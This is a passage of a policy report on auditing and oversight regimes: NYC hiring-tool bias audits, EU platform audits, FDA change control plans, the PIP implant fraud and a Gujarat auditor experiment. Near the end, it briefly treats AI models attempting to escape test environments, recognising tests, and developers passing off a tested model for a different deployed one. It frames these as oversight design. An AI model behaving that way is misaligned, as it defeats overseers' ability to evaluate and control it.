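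The committee's minutes are confidential too. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory complained. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had ruled in favour of public access to finished standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November, Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

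Some confidentiality is useful, since an engineer may admit in private that the test their employer prefers is poor. CEN and CENELEC could keep such conversations confidential and still publish a list of members with their employers and clients. Readers would know which companies helped to write a test, though not what each person argued for.

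## Audits already required: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the EU

Europe's standards committees have not yet decided how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may show. New York City has required employers to measure that gap every year since July 2023, but it hasn't set a limit either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, which use algorithms to recommend and remove content. Under both laws, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers have already collected and examined the reports published under each law.

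### How New York City measures bias

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law places these duties on the employer, not the vendor, so a New York hospital that bought the nurse-ranking tool would have to commission the audit even though the vendor holds much of the data the auditor needs.

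The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

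US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity. This four-fifths rule is a rough guideline, not the legal definition of discrimination, and New York's law doesn't include it. The hospital could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a hospital, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the hospital interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the actual selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women,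 and the ratio is 0.33. The hospital could comply fully without anyone calculating the second ratio.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals using the same software could therefore have different duties. A hospital that ranks nurses mainly by the tool's score needs an audit, but one that says its managers' interview notes count for more does not, and applicants have no way to check that claim.

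*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a job applicant might. In autumn 2023, the students checked a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

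The study cannot show how many of the 95% broke the law. Some employers may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover theirs. Some may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and not published it. Others may have sent their notices by email or posted their audits where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

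Hidden audits are the most troubling possibility, because the law gives employers a reason to hide them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the person suing. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below 0.8. This pattern fits selective publication but doesn't prove it.

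### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection, up to November 2024. It contained 116 audits, in 44 reports by eleven known auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That is a much higher share than nine in 386, but each audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if just one is below 0.8. All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

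Even the reassuring ratios are uncertain, because applicants often don't state their race or sex and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. At least some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 72 ÷ 250, or 28.8%, and the ratio would drop to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to every audit that disclosed how many applicants were left out, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants left out had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

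The choice of data caused other problems. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, so the hospital could post results that include few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which favour no group on average, however biased the tool is.

The audits also don't reliably keep up with the tools. The law requires a new audit every year but not after an update, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same gap. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Without a version number for the tool, a reader who saved both reports could not tell whether a better ratio came from a fairer tool or a different set of applicants.

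The audits still revealed information that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law normally sees such figures only after someone complains. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for its New York jobs, though nobody knows whether the human reviewers who replaced them were any fairer.

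### A regulator waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and for the first two years it relied mainly on complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to know that a tool had scored the application, that the law covered the tool and that the audit was missing. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

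The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed this record in December 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective". Complaints were missing partly because calls to the city's hotline often didn't reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools, 75% never got through to it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Department staff had not used their own formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

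The Comptroller recommended that the department find out why people rarely complain, look for leads beyond complaints and review employers more systematically (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The department accepted most of the recommendations and, according to DLA Piper, also agreed to hold interviews and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with the problem of scope, since an official who watches a recruiter use the software can see how much the score counts.

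The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official. It also has a bigger budget, more staff and a research division that can handle data-heavy investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the AI strategy Levine set out in autumn 2026 stressed enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These changes remove some of the excuses Mayuga gave. But the department's other priorities include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and it will have to divide its staff between these and hiring audits.

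Connecticut's SB 5 borrows parts of New York City's framework, but it will require employers to give notices, starting in October 2027, without requiring audits. Since January 2026, an amendment to Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on their workers or applicants, but no one has to measure that effect regularly. Combining this ban with New York City's audit requirement, which leaves other laws to prohibit discrimination, would be stronger than either alone.

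### How the EU audits its largest platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. The European Commission decides which services count as very large online platforms or search engines, normally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. Anyone can therefore see if a company on the list has not published an audit.

Article 37 of the Act requires each company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and to give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the company related advice in the previous twelve months, and its fee must not depend on the result. No public authority picks or approves the auditor. The Commission's detailed rules require the company itself to verify that the auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits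 under the Digital Services Act*.

The auditor can reach one of three opinions, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. "Positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" typically means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" means that it did not comply. With any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion on some point must explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer.

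Suppose the auditor of a video platform finds that users' reports of illegal content often go unanswered, and recommends fixing the problem within three months. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that either sets out what it will do or justifies not following the recommendation and describes any alternative. It must send the audit report and the implementation report to the Commission and its national regulator, and publish both, though it may remove confidential material from the published versions. Illinois did not include a duty to respond publicly to the auditor in SB 315.

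The Commission is not bound by the auditor's opinion. It can open its own investigation, demand documents and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What the platforms' auditors found

The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered nineteen platforms and search engines, some of which belong to the same company. The reports were 109 to 350 pages long and almost 3,000 pages in all, by Deloitte's count. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that only one of the nineteen received a clean result, while the other 18 received "adverse" or "qualified" opinions. A qualified opinion can mean that a platform complied except on particular points, so the 18 platforms did not necessarily ignore the law. Still, the auditors were willing to criticise the clients who paid them, which is surprising given the record of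 issuer-pays arrangements in some other industries.

The auditors were much gentler on the duties that matter most. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. Most first-round opinions on these articles were positive or positive with comments, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. Only the social network X received any negative opinions. The auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk it identified to some countermeasure. A platform could pass that check with thorough documentation of risks to teenagers, even if its countermeasures did little to protect them.

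The Act leaves many of its terms open. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that in the first round, platforms often decided for themselves what compliance meant. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' reports in a "timely" manner. If one company defines that as a day and another as a week, both can satisfy their auditors while offering very different service. Deloitte also found that platforms interpreted terms differently. KPMG found that some risk assessments did not estimate how likely or how harmful a risk was, which makes it hard to tell whether the company prioritized the right risks.

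Negative findings were concentrated on more concrete duties. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) looks at the second round of audits, which covered 21 platforms and two search engines. Content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject, and KPMG singled out the tools for reporting illegal content and gaps in terms and conditions. An auditor can easily test whether a reporting button works, and a broken one is cheap to fix. The auditor needs better evidence to tell a client that its recommendation algorithm harms teenagers, and doing so risks a much bigger argument.

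Four auditors also declined to give an opinion on the systemic-risk duties of companies that the Commission was already investigating over those duties. An auditor might reasonably not want to contradict a regulator in the middle of a case, but this left the public with no independent opinion on whether the platforms that worried the regulator most were meeting those duties.

It is hard to say how often the auditors and the Commission would agree. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These violations fall under different duties from those in Articles 34 and 35, so the fine is not evidence for or against the auditor's negative opinions on systemic risk. A fair test would compare the auditors' and the Commission's findings on the same duty over the same period,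 but the disclaimers rule out many such comparisons.

Before the audits, outsiders mostly had to rely on figures that platforms reported about themselves. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that researchers often doubted whether those figures were accurate or complete. Doubts remain, but the audit reports break the vague question of whether a platform obeys the law into dozens of separate findings, each of which a journalist or regulator can follow up the next year. The reports also revealed how platforms privately defined compliance, so critics can now compare and challenge those definitions.

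### Which weaknesses matter most

The most damaging flaw in New York's law is that employers can decide whether it covers their tools, which undermines the rest of the law. The city can't fine an employer for a missing audit until it knows the employer needed one, and researchers can't tell whether bias is falling if they see only the audits employers chose to post. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and putting every report in one public archive. Together these changes would give New York something close to the EU's list of platforms. They would also burden small employers whose software barely affects their decisions, though most could share a vendor's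 audit if the auditor reported each employer's results separately.

New York's next problem is its reliance on complaints, which is easier to fix. The EU doesn't depend on them because every audit report goes to the Commission automatically. If New York kept its reports in a central archive, officials could notice a missing or careless one without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain.

The main weakness of the EU's audit rules is their vague criteria, and New York's experience shows that an exact formula would not be enough to fix this. The city defines the impact ratio so that it can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also let auditors decide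 how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Some of these disagreements were probably impossible to foresee, but a regulator could resolve them once the first reports revealed them. New York's department could specify the comparison group and restrict the use of test data. The Commission could use the strictest workable definition of "timely" that any platform had adopted as the starting point for all of them. Neither law sets a date for such revisions, so auditors can keep making the same choices each year until an official decides to review them.

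## Medical devices: private reviewers and software changes approved in advance

New York City requires a new bias audit every year, but not when a vendor updates its hiring tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, is stricter: a maker must normally apply again before selling a device with changes that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, which stays much the same for years, but less well for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time, whereas makers of AI devices expect to keep changing them.

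The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce those changes later without a new application. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, the first plans appeared in 2020, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, according to the law firm Covington's client note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

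### What the maker promises

A plan has three parts. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes them in detail, and the guidance FDA reissued in August 2025 keeps them. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

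The FDA recommends that a maker's plan contain a short list of specific changes, each tied to a test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the agency's examples, software flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube seems misplaced, so that a radiologist looks at those first. Under the plan, the maker may improve the software's accuracy and make it work with more X-ray machines. A maker that also trains the software to detect collapsed lungs has to apply again, even if the new function is just as accurate.

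### Retraining an image reader for a new scanner

Suppose this software finds 90% of misplaced tubes, and its maker wants to add an X-ray machine that produces images with a different contrast. (The figures here are invented.) The maker's plan might contain these promises:

- The maker will retrain the model on images from the new machine, and test it on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
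- The share of misplaced tubes that the model finds must have a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the test result, that starts no lower than 87%.
- On the old machines, the model may do no more than two percentage points worse than the original version, and it may not raise more false alarms.
- If the model misses any of these targets, hospitals keep the previous version.

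The retrained model finds 364 of 400 misplaced tubes, or 91%. The confidence interval starts at about 88%, so the model passes. If the maker had tested it on 100 misplaced tubes and it had found 91, the interval would have started at about 84% and the model would have failed. Under a plan that required "at least 87% accuracy" without a confidence interval, the model would have passed either test, although the smaller one is much weaker evidence. The plan also needs the limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every X-ray will find every misplaced tube.

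If an update fails a test, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and withhold the update. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable if, say, a batch of image files was corrupt, but a maker that finds such causes too readily can get a bad model through by luck. A model with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

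The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If each update only had to score within two points of the last one, five updates could take the software from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The agency also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update if problems appear after release. Here, the maker might restore the old version if the software scored below 87% in hospitals' checks for two months in a row.

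A maker generally cannot change the tests in its plan without a new application. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software has to determine the right answers for its test by a different method from the one in its plan. It probably needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change to the software. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out that most changes to the plan also need a new application.

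At least one maker has published an account of such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports on Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. The protocol also called for a check that the new version did not do worse for particular groups of patients.

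### Few plans, and little monitoring after sale

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. Few have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the 794 devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4%. For 72% of those plans, public documents disclosed all the elements the researchers looked for, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For the rest, a hospital could not learn everything it might want to know about how its software may change from those documents.

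Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding makers back. One plausible reason is that a plan helps only makers that know, when they apply, what they will want to change a year or two later. The forty-three plans are too few and too recent to show whether devices with plans are safer than those without.

Recalls give a rough measure of how often the original review misses a fault. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, which linked 60 of them (about 6%) to 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so ordinary use exposed many faults quickly. The share of devices recalled will probably rise, because the newest had been on sale only briefly.

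A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. If the feeding-tube software slips from 90% to 85% because a hospital's patients have changed, each extra miss looks like the misses doctors already expect. *AEGIS* explains that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. Better test scores also don't prove that patients benefit. Most cleared AI devices have never been tested on patient outcomes, according to *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

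The maker runs the tests in its plan, and the FDA does not intend to check again whether each update was good enough. The method therefore depends on the maker keeping honest records. A French manufacturer of breast implants did not keep honest records, and its private reviewer failed to notice for more than a decade.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and needed approval from a notified body to sell them in the EU. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997 and later reviewed the implants' design. The design documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone.

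TÜV Rheinland's auditors read procedures and design documents and visited PIP's factory regularly. They announced their visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the containers of industrial silicone and the related paperwork. Between 1998 and 2008, the auditors never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

Either check might have exposed the fraud. Suppose a company sells 10,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs three tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only one tonne of the approved kind, the other implants contain something else. A company can forge its own production log fairly easily, but making the log agree with a supplier's invoices is harder.

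The fraud came out because French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. In March 2010, the French regulator inspected the factory, discovered the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland argued, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. Quality-system audits are designed to find careless companies and work poorly against one that prepares false records for the auditor. But the auditors also had reason to look harder, because FDA inspectors had visited PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a public warning letter about how it made its saline implants.

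### Whether the reviewer must pay

PIP went bankrupt, so injured women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, asked for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the device rules had required of TÜV Rheinland.

In February 2017, the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a negligent body must compensate them.

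National courts reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients for negligence. In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. The country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

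Under the EU court's rule, a reviewer must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, so a reviewer that looks at very little will seldom have to investigate. Making reviewers liable for every fraud they miss would remove that advantage, but few companies would then accept the work, and those that did would charge heavily. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by listing the checks a reviewer must perform and making it liable for skipping them. This is stricter than the broad immunity that the two US House texts would give independent verification organisations, but an honest reviewer would still not be liable if a clever fraud got past the required checks.

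### Stricter supervision, then a queue

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to audit each maker at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a maker bought or produced matches the number of devices it finished. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same maker for more than three years in a row.

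The regulation also tightened supervision of the notified bodies, though device makers still choose and pay them. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the national authority in inspecting each applicant. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless their government covers the risk.

Every existing notified body had to qualify again under the new regulation. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the PIP scandal became public, but fewer than 40 had qualified by the start of 2023. Demand for reviews rose at the same time, because devices already on the market needed new certificates and much medical software that makers had previously certified themselves now needed an outside review.

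The Commission counted 8,120 applications from makers and 1,990 certificates issued by notified bodies by October 2022. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023, EU legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, because hospitals were at risk of running short of devices. The shortage of reviewers therefore allowed devices to stay on sale for years longer under approvals from the older system, which had failed to stop PIP.

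The EU could have avoided some of this by qualifying enough reviewers before it set the deadline for makers. Approving changes in advance would also shorten such a queue. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act allows advance approval for AI systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it does not specify how precisely the provider must describe the changes.

### When nobody can list the changes

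A change plan works because the maker can state what the device is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know what the model will learn from a new round of training.

Retraining can give even a narrow device an unexpected ability. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor to detect when a patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the monitor can now predict instability. The maker must apply again before adding prediction to the device's official uses. This rule meaningfully restricts a hospital monitor, but it would do little for a chatbot that unexpectedly became good at breaking into computers, because users could exploit that ability whether or not the developer advertised it.

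In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that such devices accept open-ended questions, perform many tasks and may change when somebody updates the underlying model. The FDA paper bases its approach on medical training. Doctors take exams, practise under supervision and undergo reassessment, but no examiner tests them on every possible case. A generative device would likewise go through standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then trials closer to real care. Its maker could repeat the standard tests after a change.

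This approach suits general-purpose AI better than a list of permitted changes does, because the developer would only have to commit to the tests that every update must pass, not predict what an update will do.

The company selling a product may not control updates to the model inside it. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product even if another company supplies the model, and asks what contracts or technical controls could help the maker respond to that company's updates. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, proposes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeating a fixed test every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. The vendor of the nurse-ranking tool could do this cheaply with a few hundred stored applications, though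 the test would detect only changes that affected the results for those applications.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this exchange, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version at one moment, and that some failures appear only in use. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, is more doubtful. She writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. She also points out that the current rules require new testing when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct change. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

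The exchange makes sense where mistakes are small, visible and reversible. It is a bad exchange for medical devices while the FDA's own database cannot detect a gradual decline in performance. It would be reckless for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

For such dangers, a developer could set limits in advance on what any new version may do. It might promise, for example, not to put into use any version that tries to escape its test environment in more than 1 in 1,000 trials, and to keep the previous version in service until outsiders have investigated. Showing at 95% confidence that a version meets this limit takes about 3,000 independent trials without an escape attempt. After only 300 such trials, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. Even 3,000 mean little if the model recognises that it is being tested.

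Two other parts of the FDA's method would need to change. The agency asks makers to keep test data separate from training data, but a developer under commercial pressure might train on the test data, so an outside evaluator should keep the test questions. The fallback of restoring an old version cannot undo an attack by a prototype still in training, so some tests would have to take place before training ends.

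PIP submitted one gel for review and sold another. An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by having one version of a model tested and then offering customers a different one. An evaluator can check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one taken, without warning, from the servers that customers use. Computing bills could also help expose deception, as PIP's invoices might have. If a developer reports three large training runs but the bills show enough computing for five, the evaluator should ask what the rest was for. An evaluator who already works inside the company could make these checks on any day.

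## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a factory experiment, company accounts, credit ratings and aircraft

PIP chose and paid the company that certified its breast implants, and Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. The PIP scandal alone can't show how often auditors skew their reports to please clients, or whether different terms would make them stop. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on both questions among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

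### How Gujarat's factories bought clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private firm visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory picks the firm and negotiates the fee.

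The court foresaw the conflict of interest. The Board certifies the auditors and must recertify them every two years. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate. Illinois does not officially approve AI auditors or require companies to rotate them.

Judging by the prices, these safeguards weren't working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Some auditors were evidently saving money by not taking all the samples. The Board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed them up, but they lost.

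### What changed when factories lost the choice

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly placed 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
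- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

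Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system so the researchers could measure how honestly auditors ordinarily reported. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7% of factories exceeded it, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, just low enough to keep them out of trouble, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

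Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

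The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. At factories that discharged water without further treatment, one measure of organic waste had a standard deviation of about 200 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

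The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also affect the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

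The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports exposed the dirtiest factories to the Board's harshest penalties. When the Board acted on a reading above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when the reading was below one and a half times the limit.

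### Why no single part can take the credit

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the common pool, the re-checks or the bonuses achieved alone. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work without the others. If a factory can still choose its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checks the work, an auditor with a generous fixed fee can keep the money and invent the readings. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little can't afford to take the samples.

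The evidence on the bonuses is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while it stayed flat in the old system. The timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the start date, and something else could have changed at the new year.

Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation. An auditor who had been skipping the samples earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system but had to spend about 26,000 more to do the work properly.

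More frequent government inspections also seem to have achieved less than better audits did. In a parallel experiment, the researchers raised the number of official inspections from about two a year to four. Their report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found in a preliminary analysis that the Board cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. They attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty.

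Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed price. A polluter can evidently fund its own audit without controlling it, as long as it can't pick the auditor or bargain over the fee. J-PAL doesn't report whether the audits stayed honest after the researchers left. The researchers warned that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

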